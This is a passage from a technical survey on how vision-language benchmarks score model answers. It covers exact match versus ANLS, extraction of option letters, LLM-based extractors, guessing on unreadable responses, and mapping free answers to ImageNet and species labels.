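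These gaps are about as large as the 9.2-point correction, so much of the correction might disappear under ANLS, the benchmark's own metric. But the match in size proves little by itself. The older models made far more errors, so more of their answers could earn partial credit under ANLS, and some of that credit goes to real misreadings. ANLS also gives a score of 0 to some answers that the judge would accept. In an example from Ye and colleagues, "SEPTRA Suspension" scores 0 for the medication "SEPTRA" because the extra word makes up most of the string. The 9.2 points are best read as an estimate of what exact match misses on ST-VQA, so they can't be added to a published ANLS score.

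The number of references explains part of the difference between ST-VQA and TextVQA. ST-VQA stores one or two answers per question, and TextVQA stores ten. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* reports that when ten more people answered each of 1,000 ST-VQA questions, the majority agreed with the stored answer in 84.1% of cases. On the other questions, a model could give the most common human answer and still fail exact match.

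The audit used 26,074 of ST-VQA's 31,791 questions. Since 26,308 of the dataset's questions are for training, most of the audited questions must be training questions. InternVL3 beats GPT-5.4 by 7.9 points on ST-VQA but trails it on the document and chart benchmarks, as one would expect if InternVL3 had been trained on these questions. A model that has learned the references' wording has fewer correct answers rejected, so the correction could be larger on new questions.

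### Answer types and prompts

False rejections depend partly on the kind of answer a question calls for. Ye and colleagues sorted the questions into four main types and measured the share of the open models' official errors that the judge accepted for each:

| Answer type | Example of an accepted answer (reference) | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | "Austria and Chile" (Austria, Chile) | 39.2% |
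| Names and phrases read off the image | "SEPTRA Suspension" (SEPTRA) | 36.4% |
| Codes | "The women's gym is located in C-5." (C-5) | 21.4% |
| Numbers, dates and yes/no | "seven sources" (7) | 21.1% |

The pattern makes sense because numbers leave little room for rewording, while a list can differ from its reference in its items, their order, and the words or punctuation between them.

However, answer type only weakly predicts whether the judge accepted an answer that official scoring marked wrong. In the paper's analysis, it explains 2.4% of the variation, compared with 3.3% for a split into numbers and text and 5.0% for the benchmark. Also, 42% of all questions, and almost half of those in ST-VQA, fit none of the four types and go into a residual group. The benchmark and its scoring rule are therefore a better starting point for estimating how many of a model's errors are false.

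The prompt also affects the verdict, most strongly on benchmarks where the audit found small corrections. Across seven harmless rewordings, Gemma3's official verdict flipped on an average of 20.4% of DocVQA questions and 29.4% of InfographicVQA questions, compared with 6.3% on ST-VQA. InternVL3 was steadier, at 8.5%, 15.7% and 2.9%. Gemma3's DocVQA score also fell by an average of 16.8 points. Together with the 20.4% flip rate, this implies that about 18.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and only 1.8% from wrong to right, which is too one-sided to be random variation. Longer answers are a likely cause, because ANLS penalizes every extra character. The small correction for DocVQA therefore applies only to the prompt used in the audit.

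When a new prompt flips a verdict, the model may have changed its answer or only its wording. Ye and colleagues try to separate the two with a second score, called "true". When they changed only the text around the question, the official score fell by 4.7 points while the "true" score rose by 0.5, and they conclude that the answers had mostly changed in form. But the "true" score is also a string score, and they recomputed it after restoring reference answers missing from some older files. The gap between the two scores may come partly from those missing references, and it can't show how many answers kept their meaning.

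### Errors the audit could not find

The researchers audited only answers that the official rules had marked wrong, so their correction could only raise scores. It still counted wrong answers that the rules had accepted. If these were as common on TextVQA as in Mañas and colleagues' data (1.72% of all answers), removing them would cancel about a third of the 4.9-point correction. The omission matters more for ChartQA, where the 5% margin accepts years that are decades off. The 0.2-point correction on ChartQA's machine-written half shows that the rule rejects few correct answers there, but it does not measure how many wrong answers the rule accepts.

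Such errors can be large when a scoring script assigns unclear responses to the option with the most similar spelling. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined a multiple-choice benchmark that does this. Among 110 responses that didn't give an option letter, people found that the model had chosen an option in only 23%, but the script marked 72% of them as correct.

Because the judge can't see the image, the correction could be too large or too small. Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could judge each of 100 answers from the references alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11, mostly because the annotators had missed a valid answer. In such cases, a text-only judge may reject a correct answer that no annotator thought of, or accept a plausible one that doesn't fit the image. The risk is probably smaller for questions about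 printed text, which usually have one right answer, than for questions about the everyday scenes in that sample.

A wrong reference is harder to deal with, because a judge that relies on it will reject the right answer just as exact match does. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) re-examined a long-document benchmark by checking questions that a system had answered confidently but was marked wrong on, and corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries. One question asked for the percentage change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods, which fell from 156 to 62. The reference answer was 60.3%, without the minus sign, so a system that answered −60.3% lost the point. Zhang notes that such mistakes lower the scores of strong systems the most, since a weak system would have got the question wrong anyway.

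Nobody has measured how many of the errors in Ye and colleagues' audit come from bad questions or references, but the number may not be small. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 random TextVQA questions and found five that were too vague or didn't require reading the text in the image. In GQA, another image benchmark, it found nine wrong reference answers in 100. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that label errors are more common among the items models get wrong, so sets of failed questions are likely to have more flaws than random samples.

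### Repairing the comparison

Some false rejections can be corrected without a judge. Ye and colleagues wrote a set of fixed rules and applied them to the open models' 166,731 stored answers, without running any model again. They tried trimming the answers, such as cutting "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006". They also tried expanding the references to include other standard ways of writing the same answer.

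Trimming the answers raised the average score by 0.26 points, widening the references raised it by 1.06, and doing both raised it by 1.34. There was little to trim because the prompts had already asked for short answers. Scores on lists rose the most, by 3.61 points, nearly all of it from wider references. The whole run took about 45 seconds on an 80-core machine.

The repair recovered 17.44% of the answers the judge had accepted. On ST-VQA it added 1.71 points, less than a fifth of the judge's correction. This fits the 400 cases that Mañas and colleagues sorted. Only a small minority of those mismatches were differences of form, and most involved other valid answers, synonyms or a different level of detail.

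The repair may also have let in some wrong answers. Ye and colleagues report that it turned only four accepted answers into rejections, but they don't report how many wrong answers it turned into acceptances. Their totals imply that it changed about 2,240 answers from rejected to accepted, and the judge had accepted only about 2,000 of these. The other 240 could be correct answers that the judge missed, since a recall of 95.5% implies that it missed roughly 500 across the audit. They could also be wrong answers that the repair accepted, and only a human check could determine which they are.

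Benchmark designers can build in the same tolerance from the start. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) describes a document benchmark whose questions were chosen to have exact, unambiguous answers. Its rules treat two dates as matching if they name the same calendar day, require version numbers such as 1.2.3 to match exactly, and use ANLS to allow small differences in ordinary text. The rules also specify a format for models' answers, which makes the final answer easier to find.

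## Finding the final answer in a long response

A required format helps only if the model follows it and the scorer parses it correctly. Both are harder when a model reasons at length, because it usually discusses answers it later rejects. The problem is clearest in multiple-choice questions answered in free text, where the final answer is a single letter and a scorer that extracts the wrong one gets the whole question wrong.

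Suppose the dog photograph has four options: A (Saint Bernard), B (Labrador), C (Poodle) and D (Newfoundland). A model writes: "The black coat suggests B, and B also loves water. But B would be lighter, and D has exactly this heavy build." The response then ends in one of three ways, and the table shows which letter each extraction rule should return.

| Rule | Ends "Answer: D" | Ends "Answer: D. I nearly chose B." | Ends "So it is the Newfoundland." |
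|---|---|---|---|
| First option letter | B | B | B |
| Most frequent option letter | B | B | B |
| Last option letter | D | B | D |
| Last marked answer | D | D | nothing |
| Language model asked which option was meant | D | D | D |

Taking the first option letter as the answer suits models that answer first and explain afterwards. Choosing the most frequent letter fails for these models because most of the response discusses the option the model rejects. VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, a script for scoring the Chinese benchmark CMMMU, still takes the most frequent candidate.

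Taking the last letter works better, but a closing remark can cause an error. *ABCD* (2026) describes the standard script for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. If the script's earlier patterns fail, it takes the last stand-alone letter from A to J. That range includes "I", so "Probably D, I think" is scored as option I.

The word "A" can also be mistaken for an answer choice. InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py*, a script for a chart benchmark, adds a space to each end of the response, looks for a letter in brackets, and then looks for a letter with a space on each side. In "A large black dog. The answer is D, because of its build", the script finds only the "A" at the start because a comma follows the D.

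A marked answer is a line such as "Answer: D" or, in mathematics, a result inside a box. When the prompt asks for a marker, searching for it is the best of the simple rules because it skips the reasoning. Small differences in how the marker is written can still make the search fail. *ABCD* found that most models wrote "answer is" in the expected way in over 95% of responses, but two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70–80%, mainly because they left out spaces.

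The patterns used to extract answers can contain mistakes. One in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matches "answer", then a colon or space, then any letter in upper or lower case. As printed, it would extract "I" from "The answer is D" by matching the first letter of "is". This probably does little harm, because a language model also extracts an answer from every response, and its answer takes priority.

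### Patterns first, then a language model

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 3,200 multiple-choice questions about images, is an early example of a now-common design. It first uses rules to look for an option letter in the response. If the rules find none, it gives GPT-4 the question, the options and the response, and asks which option the response matches. GPT-4 can return "Z" if the response is very different from all of them. GPT-4 does not receive the image or the reference answer.

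The second step matters most for models that often answer in words. These are six of the models in the study:

| Model | Responses the rules could read | Accuracy with rules alone | Accuracy with GPT-4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 85.7% | 47.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| MiniCPM-V | 95.2% | 70.9% | 75.4% |
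| IDEFICS-9B | 96.6% | 58.4% | 59.9% |

With rules alone, VisualGLM was 18.5 points behind IDEFICS. With GPT-4 added, it was 3.2 points ahead. Qwen-VL-Plus also overtook MiniCPM-V.

To check GPT-4's choices, volunteers read about 420 of the responses that the rules could not match to an option and matched them by hand. GPT-4 had chosen the same option in 91.5% of cases. If its error rate was the same for every model, it misread about 3% of all VisualGLM responses and 0.7% of all GPT-4V responses.

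The results for MiniCPM-V look odd. The rules failed to extract an answer from 4.8% of its responses, yet using GPT-4 on those responses raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which implies that about 94% of them were scored as correct, compared with 74% of the responses the rules could handle. This comparison is rough because the match rates cover all of MMBench and the accuracies only part of it. MiniCPM-V may have written longer answers to easy questions, but GPT-4 may also have worked out some answers itself and interpreted vague responses to match. *REST* (2025), which tests models on several mathematics problems at once, tries to prevent this by telling its extractor not to answer the original question.

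*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) uses the same two steps to study 61 ways of wording a multiple-choice prompt, with GPT-4o mini performing the second step. The extracted letter matched the one a person would infer for 99.7% of InternVL2.5-38B's responses and 99.3% of GPT-4o's. These rates cover easy responses as well as difficult ones, so they don't show that GPT-4o mini is a better extractor than MMBench's GPT-4.

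This design uses the language model only when the rules find no answer, so nothing corrects the rules when they pick the wrong letter, such as the "A" in "A large black dog". In August 2025, OpenCompass changed the rules in *VLMEvalKit*, its toolkit that includes MMBench's evaluation code, to pass more responses to a language model. According to the toolkit's release notes, scores on multiple-choice benchmarks rose slightly as a result. The same model can therefore score higher on a newer version of the toolkit.

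*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* avoids the weakness by sending every response to GPT-4o mini. The main objection to this approach is cost. *REST* kept its rules because a language model costs more and might give less stable results, even though replacing them with a language-model extractor raised two models' scores by between 0.3 and 5.0 points across five sets of mathematics problems. That choice is hard to justify where the score rose from 36.06% to 41.05%. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) chose a language-model judge after comparing both methods with 1,200 human verdicts.

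Extraction is also harder when the answer is one of hundreds of names instead of one of four letters. In *You May Speak Freely* (2025), a language model extracted the right species name from 79–98% of responses, depending on the model.

### When the scorer finds no answer

Some responses contain no answer to extract. The model may refuse, ask for clarification, or reach its length limit while still reasoning. The software can also lose an answer the model gave. OpenCompass warns that an Excel cell holds at most 32,767 characters, so saving a longer response to Excel can cut off the end, where the answer usually is.

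*LEMON* (2026), a benchmark of instructional videos, follows the simplest policy, which is to mark such responses wrong. Ismithdeen and colleagues do the same, except that they leave out questions that GPT-4o refuses to answer on safety grounds. This favors GPT-4o, because those refusals don't lower its score. MMBench counts refusals as wrong, but Liu and colleagues also estimate what each model would score if it had answered those questions correctly. GPT-4V's score rises from 74.3% to 76.2%. Publishing both scores is better, because readers can see how much refusals affect the result.

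An evaluator can also ask the model again when a response is unreadable. If this happens to 10% of responses purely by chance, one retry reduces the share to 1%. But the same prompt often leads to the same problem, especially if the model always picks the most likely next word. Retries also give some models more attempts than others.

Some scripts, including those for MMMU, CMMMU and *ABCD*, guess when they can't read a response. The *Evaluation Guidelines* for MMMU, a benchmark of illustrated questions from many academic subjects, warn that results may differ slightly between runs because the script picks an answer at random in these cases. The CMMMU script also picks at random, and the next line of its code, now disabled, would return an empty answer instead.

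If a scorer picks a random option whenever it can't read a response, guessing adds u/k to the score on average, where u is the share of unreadable responses and k is the number of options per question. When 10% of responses are unreadable, this adds 2.5 percentage points with four options and 1 point with ten.

A bonus of this size can change a ranking. Suppose model A always gives a readable answer and is right on 60% of questions. Model B gives readable, correct answers to 58% and unreadable responses to another 10%. B is two points behind if unreadable responses count as wrong, but half a point ahead on average if the scorer guesses.

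Guessing also adds noise. If the script guesses at random on 100 of 1,000 four-option questions, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The score for the same responses would typically be about 0.4 percentage points above or below its average on each run.

An unreadable response often contains a real answer, which weakens the argument for guessing that a model that gives no answers should score the same as one that answers at random. If every MMBench question had four options, guessing would have given VisualGLM about 9 points for its unreadable responses, whereas GPT-4 found correct answers in them worth 23 points. Marking them all wrong would have given the model no points, which is even further off, but anyone who repeats the scoring gets the same result.

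A language model can also guess if its instructions force it to choose an option. In *AMUSE* (2025), a benchmark of videos with several speakers, the rules for extracting an answer fail when a response asks for clarification or names several options. GPT-4 then has to pick the option closest in meaning. A request for clarification isn't close to any option, so the letter GPT-4 returns is a guess. MMBench lets the model return "Z" when no option matches.

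### Keeping the reference out of extraction

An extractor that is given the reference may extract the right answer from a response that gave a wrong one. Suppose a response discusses both B and D and gives B as its final answer, but the reference is D. A program that searches the response for "D", as containment does, will mark it correct. A language model that is given the reference can make the same mistake by interpreting an unclear response to match it.

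Searching the whole response for the reference answer can greatly overstate the accuracy of models that reason aloud. Suppose a model narrows every question down to two options, the correct option is one of them 80% of the time, and the model chooses it in three quarters of those cases. Its accuracy is 60%, but the search would give 80%.

*ASTERISM*, the multi-image benchmark, avoids this by taking the last explicit answer without consulting the reference. Each question has an expected format, such as an option letter, a number with permitted units, or a short text with accepted alternatives. The answer can be an "Answer:" line, a boxed answer or, if the prompt asked for one, a bare answer. The scorer doesn't use a language model, and it rejects hedged answers that name several options. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) similarly accepts an extracted answer only if it contains exactly one option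 letter.

The *ASTERISM* scorer made no extraction errors on 2.66 million synthetic outputs, which included correct, wrong, empty and hedged answers. This is good evidence that the code works as intended, but the test covered only the kinds of answer its writers had thought of. The scorer also agreed with an annotator on 599 of 600 real outputs. This result is more informative about actual use, but all 600 outputs came from one model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. By a standard calculation, one disagreement in 600 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.9% for that model, and other models may write their answers differently.

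*ASTERISM* also ran the official scoring code of eight benchmarks on the same responses from 21 models. For EMMA, a benchmark of multimodal reasoning, the official code sometimes took a letter from the reasoning text as the answer. One model scored 17.5 points higher under that code than under *ASTERISM*'s own rules. That is only 11 of the sample's 63 questions, but the average difference was still 3.3 points, and 17 of the 210 pairs of models changed order. For VLM2-Bench, the official code rejected answers such as "A)" and numbers written as words, which lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points. These differences measure disagreement between two scorers, only one of which people checked against real outputs.

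Removing the reasoning before extraction prevents some of these errors. In September 2025, OpenCompass added an option to VLMEvalKit that stores a model's marked reasoning separately from its answer. The documentation strongly recommends the option for reasoning models, but users have to switch it on.

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different extraction methods. MMMU lets users extract answers with its script or supply answers they extracted themselves. FlagEvalMM, an evaluation toolkit, uses a version of the MMMU code modified to make it more robust. EvalScope, another toolkit, tells models to reason step by step and finish with a line beginning "ANSWER:".

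### Whether format mistakes should cost marks

Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer in the wrong format should count as correct. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, defend strict scoring for their text-only benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages. They count an answer only if the model gives the right option letter in the specified format. They acknowledge that this may mix knowledge with the ability to follow instructions, but argue that a model often needs that ability to be useful at all. Strict rules also require few resources, and other researchers can reproduce the results exactly.

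The MMBench results are the best argument for lenient answer extraction. Rules could extract an option letter from more than 99% of OpenFlamingo v2's responses, but the model answered only 36.7% of questions correctly. For VisualGLM, rules could extract a letter from 65% of responses, and the model answered 63.1% of questions correctly. Scoring with rules alone would put the two models about 3 points apart, instead of about 26. A strict score can therefore be a poor measure of how well a model understands images.

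A required format can also change the answer itself. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.7% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, when the prompt asked for only a letter, and 66.2% when the prompt asked for the letter on the last line. They attribute such gains to the second prompt leaving room for reasoning. InternVL2.5-8B's score instead fell from 49.6% to 45.4% with the second prompt, so either format can favor some models over others.

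Lenient extraction can't repair every format failure. *Promptception* included some prompts that used the word "LETTER" after a dollar sign as a placeholder for the model's choice, and InternVL2.5-1B sometimes copied the placeholder instead of replacing it. With one such prompt, its score on the video benchmark MVBench fell by 23.6 points. This drop doesn't show that the model understood the videos less well, but a copied placeholder contains no answer to credit, so the remedy is a clearer prompt.

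As with one-word answers, the right policy depends on whether the score should measure understanding or usable output. MMBench serves both purposes by reporting each model's accuracy before and after language-model extraction, along with how often its responses were readable. Other benchmarks avoid option letters by rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones, but scoring then requires deciding whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

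## Matching free text to a fixed list of categories

Image classification datasets give each picture a category from a fixed list. ImageNet, the best known, has 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to musical instruments. A multimodal model asked what a picture shows may reply "a small brown terrier on a sofa", and the scorer then has to match that reply to one of the 1,000 labels. This step is called label mapping. It differs from extraction because the right label may not appear in the response.

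Suppose the picture's label is "Norfolk terrier". ImageNet has categories for more than twenty terrier breeds but none for terriers in general. It also has "studio couch" but not "sofa". The table shows the results of applying five methods to the sentence, using invented similarity scores.

| Method | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Look for "Norfolk terrier" in the sentence | Not found, so wrong |
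| Synonym list | Look for any label or synonym | "Studio couch", if the list includes "sofa" as a synonym, so wrong |
| Nearest label by embedding | Take the label with the highest cosine | "Border terrier" (0.71), just ahead of "Norfolk terrier" (0.70), so wrong |
| Language model chooses | Give the model the sentence and the list | Some small brown breed, or "none" if the prompt allows it |
| Constrained decoding | Let the model generate only valid labels | Some small brown breed |

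Containment requires an answer to include the full label, which is a problem when labels are long. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) used it to score ten multimodal models on Stanford Cars, whose 196 labels combine make, model and year. When the models answered freely, none scored above 0.3%. GPT-4 scored 0.1%, but it scored 58.2% when the prompt listed the labels. It could evidently recognise many of the cars, but few people or models would give a car's year without being asked.

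A synonym added to containment can match by accident, and here "sofa" turns a dog into a couch.

An embedding comparison needs no synonym list, but it always finds a nearest label, even for "I can't tell". Requiring a minimum similarity can prevent such false matches. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (2026) accepts the nearest label only if the cosine reaches a threshold chosen to maximise agreement with the correct labels. A threshold of 0.75 would leave the terrier sentence without a label. Choosing the threshold on the same images used for the final score would inflate that score.

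A language model can use knowledge that string rules lack, such as which terriers are small and brown. But if it is given only the sentence, it can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Border terrier, so any breed it picks is a guess.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. As the model writes, constrained decoding sets that probability to zero for any token that can't continue a valid label. If the model starts with "Nor", it can continue only with endings from the list, such as "folk" or "wich". The output is always a valid label, even when the most probable word by far was "terrier", which isn't on the list.

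A related method computes the probability of each full label and picks the most probable one. Labels differ in length, so the evaluator must decide whether to add up the token scores, which counts against long labels, or average them. Zhang and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than the choice of model. On Stanford Cars, BLIP-2 scored 48.8% with sums and 1.2% with averages.

### Three ways to ask about the same pictures

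The most thorough comparison of these choices comes from Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They tested five models on 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 categories, using three forms of the task:

- **Free answer.** The prompt asks for the most specific name of the main object, without a list. The scorer takes the nearest of the 1,000 labels by embedding, a method that Conti and colleagues had used before.
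- **Four options.** The prompt offers the correct label and three wrong ones, called distractors, and asks for a letter.
- **Full list.** The prompt contains all 1,000 labels and asks for one of them. The scorer lower-cases the reply and requires it to equal a label.

Models often ignore the full list and reply with something that isn't on it. Earlier studies counted such off-list answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues also report a repaired score, for which they replace each off-list answer with the nearest label. These are the results on ImageNet's original labels:

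| Model | Off-list answers | Full list, off-list counted wrong | Full list, repaired | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, scored 37.1% with free answers and could not take the full list because the prompt was too long.

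The form of the task changes the ranking. InternVL3.5 is 20.7 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision on the strict full-list score but 2.8 points behind it with free answers. GPT-4o does better with the list, which shows it the names used for scoring. LLaVA-OneVision does much better without the list, and repair closes only half the gap between its two scores. The length of the prompt may explain the rest. In a smaller test, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy also fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when each request contained ten pictures instead of one.

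About 36% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers consist only of words from some label ("terrier" would count). Another 3% match an older set of ImageNet names. The paper calls nearly all the rest "wrong", but they are simply the answers left over, so they could include good synonyms.

On pictures that show at least one of the 1,000 categories, repair turns 40.4% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers and 23.4% of GPT-4o's into correct ones. The paper reports higher shares, 44.5% and 33.6%, because it also counts pictures that show none of the categories, for which the scorer accepts any answer.

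Asking a model for a category number instead of a name removes almost all off-list answers but lowers accuracy. On a sample of 625 pictures, switching from names to numbers reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 74.2% to 70.2%.

### The text encoder changes the score

Nearest-label mapping depends on the text encoder, the model that computes the embeddings. Kisel and colleagues mapped the same free answers with three encoders. They also tried placing each name in several templates, such as "a photo of a ...", and averaging the embeddings.

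| Encoder | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 57.7% | 64.1% | 55.7% |
| Sentence-BERT with templates | 60.4% | 64.8% | 56.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 59.3% | 67.4% | 59.4% |
| SigLIP 2 with templates | 65.8% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 59.3% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding with templates | 68.7% | 70.3% | 62.0% |

Qwen3-VL's score varies by 11 points across encoders, although the answers being scored are the same. Its free answers score below the strict full-list result of 63.9% with either version of Sentence-BERT, but above it with the best encoder. Whether Qwen3-VL classifies better without a list therefore depends on the encoder. LLaVA-OneVision's free answers score above its strict full-list result with every encoder.

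The main results use whichever encoder gave each model its highest score on these same pictures. This selection slightly inflates the free-answer scores. Using Qwen3-Embedding with templates for all the models would lower GPT-4o's score by only 0.6 points.

### Easy distractors hide the differences between models

With four options, the score depends mainly on the distractors. If the alternatives to "Norfolk terrier" are "teapot", "lighthouse" and "harmonica", a model only has to recognize a dog. If the alternatives are other small terriers, it has to identify the breed.

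Kisel and colleagues chose distractors in three ways: at random, by name similarity, and from the categories that EVA-02, a conventional image classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one. The scores come from a sample of 625 pictures and use the original labels.

| Model | Random | Similar names | Confusable pictures | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |
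| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |

Random distractors make the four models look equally good, although they are up to 32 points apart on the full list. Distractors with names similar to the correct answer help only sometimes, because the things they name may look nothing like it. The nearest names to "lens cap" are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out from a picture.

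### Corrected labels help multimodal models most

ImageNet's own labels are often incomplete or wrong. Kisel and colleagues had annotators list every ImageNet category visible in each picture. They found several categories in 37.9% of the pictures and none in 4.3%. In another 9.6%, the original label was not among the new ones. The new scoring counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the picture's new labels. If a picture has no new labels, any answer counts as correct. Both the old and new scoring treat some pairs of labels as equivalent, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop".

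The corrected labels raised GPT-4o's best score from 76.4% to 82.4% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 62.0% to 70.6%. The score of EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, barely changed, going from 90.1% to 90.0%. This narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. The gap is still only 8.0 points when pictures without a label are excluded, so the automatic credit they receive doesn't explain the narrowing. Kisel and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since a classifier that learns from ImageNet's labels also learns the labelers' habits, including their mistakes.

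The new labels have flaws too. The annotation tool showed suggestions from existing models, which may have influenced the annotators. When GPT-4o's answer differed from a single new label that had replaced the original, a second review adopted GPT-4o's answer about half the time, either alone or alongside the new label. The relabelled categories leave out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify.

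### Why studies disagreed about the models' ability

In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues concluded that multimodal models are bad at image classification. Given a list of labels, GPT-4 scored 60.6% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the best version of CLIP. CLIP embeds pictures and texts in the same space and chooses the label closest to the picture, so its answer is always on the list. A multimodal model can lose points by giving an answer that isn't on the list.

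By December 2024, *Revisiting MLLMs* had concluded that the most recent multimodal models had caught up with CLIP-style models. According to Kisel and colleagues, it mostly used multiple-choice questions with at most 26 options, and harder distractors lowered one model's score by only 2.3 points. When Kisel and colleagues tested newer models on four-option questions using distractors with similar names, scores fell by 3.8 to 10.7 points. Offering few options raises scores and strict matching lowers them, so the two studies could have reached different conclusions even about the same models.

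Scoring doesn't account for all of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found. They also chose labels by probability, which rules out off-list answers, and corrected for labels that the model favors whatever the picture. This raised LLaVA-1.5's score on ImageNet from 22.8% to 47.6%, but CLIP, the model that LLaVA-1.5 uses to process pictures, scored 74.8%. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's internal activations reached 77.1%, so the model had most of the information it needed but often couldn't turn it into the right name. After further training on ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.7%, which supports the researchers' view that the main cause was a lack of suitable training data.

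Kisel and colleagues' results seem to support a conclusion between the two earlier ones. On corrected labels, GPT-4o reached 82.4%, while the best CLIP-style model, a version of SigLIP 2, reached 87.1%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that is several generations old, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Species names outside the list

Off-list answers are a bigger problem when categories are narrow. *You May Speak Freely*, the study of species recognition, examined seven datasets of birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food, with 100 to 1,486 categories each. In a hand-labelled sample of free-form responses, 34.64% named something outside the dataset's list. Of these, 70.75% still named a real species.

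Its method, nlg2choice, has two steps. The model first answers an open question about the picture, such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" The same model then receives its answer and the list of labels, but not the picture, and uses constrained decoding to select the most likely label. The comparison method applies constrained decoding directly to the picture and question. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets, with 15 wordings of each question.

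| Model | Direct constrained decoding | Two steps, first answer limited to a name | Two steps, open first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.5% | 49.1% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 37.0% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 17.1% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

On average, the two-step method raised accuracy for all three models, and removing the instruction to give only a name raised it further. Wrong answers also became closer to the correct ones. On the main bird dataset, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers that were in the right genus rose from 46.0% under direct decoding to 63.9% under the open two-step method.

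The direct method does worst when the question invites a full sentence. Without the instruction to give only a name, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.9% on the bird dataset with the direct method and 59.9% with the two-step method. This is probably because the model was about to begin with a word such as "The", but the constraint forced it to start with part of a bird's name, and that first token can determine the whole label. With only four options, the two-step method gave no consistent benefit, so its advantage seems to be specific to long lists.

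### Does a forced label measure the model's answer?

Mapping is harmless when the answer and the label mean the same thing, as with "mountain lion" and "cougar". When the answer is less specific than the label, the scorer adds information that the model never gave. If 10% of a model's answers were "terrier" and the scorer picked one of 20 terrier breeds at random for each, the model's accuracy would rise by about half a percentage point through luck. That error is small in an average, but reporting that the model had recognised those breeds would be misleading. Partial credit for broader categories is a more honest way to reward such answers.

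Mapping can also turn a wrong answer into a correct one. *You May Speak Freely* gives the example of "Glaucous Gull", which is not in the bird dataset's list, although "Glaucous-winged Gull", a different species, is. A scorer that picks the closest label would give full credit for the wrong bird. In another case, a model answered "Painted Bunting" for an image of a chipping sparrow, and the mapping step changed this to "Scarlet Tanager". Both answers were wrong, so the score was unaffected, but anyone studying the model's errors would have recorded that it confused chipping sparrows with Scarlet Tanagers, which it had not done.

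The study's human check found extraction accuracies of 79–98%, but only for responses that clearly contained a label from the list. It didn't measure how often the final label was faithful to an off-list answer, where replacement is most likely. Kisel and colleagues count a repair as successful if the resulting label fits the picture, but a label can fit the picture without being what the model's words meant.

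Sometimes the list lacks a good answer. In one ImageNet picture, GPT-4o identified a seagull, but ImageNet has no category for gulls. The original label was "breakwater" and the corrected labels were "albatross" and "mountain". Forcing a choice from the list would hide the model's actual answer.

Multiple-choice questions can hide disagreement in the same way. In the sample of 625 pictures, the annotators rejected the original label for 55. Yet GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the distractors were random, so it must have chosen nearly all of the rejected labels. The options didn't include the corrected label, so the model had no better choice.

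Forcing a label suits a product that must assign every picture to a category, but a scorer that measures recognition should be able to return "none". As with extraction, it helps to report the score before and after repair, along with the share of off-list answers. People checking repaired answers should judge whether each label means what the model wrote, not just whether it fits the picture.

### Emotion labels that overlap

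Emotions are harder to map because several labels can be right at once and their meanings overlap. *OV-MER* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of film and television clips with 236 emotion labels in total. Most clips have two to four. A model can name any number of emotions in any words, so the scorer has to compare two sets of labels and decide which words count as the same.

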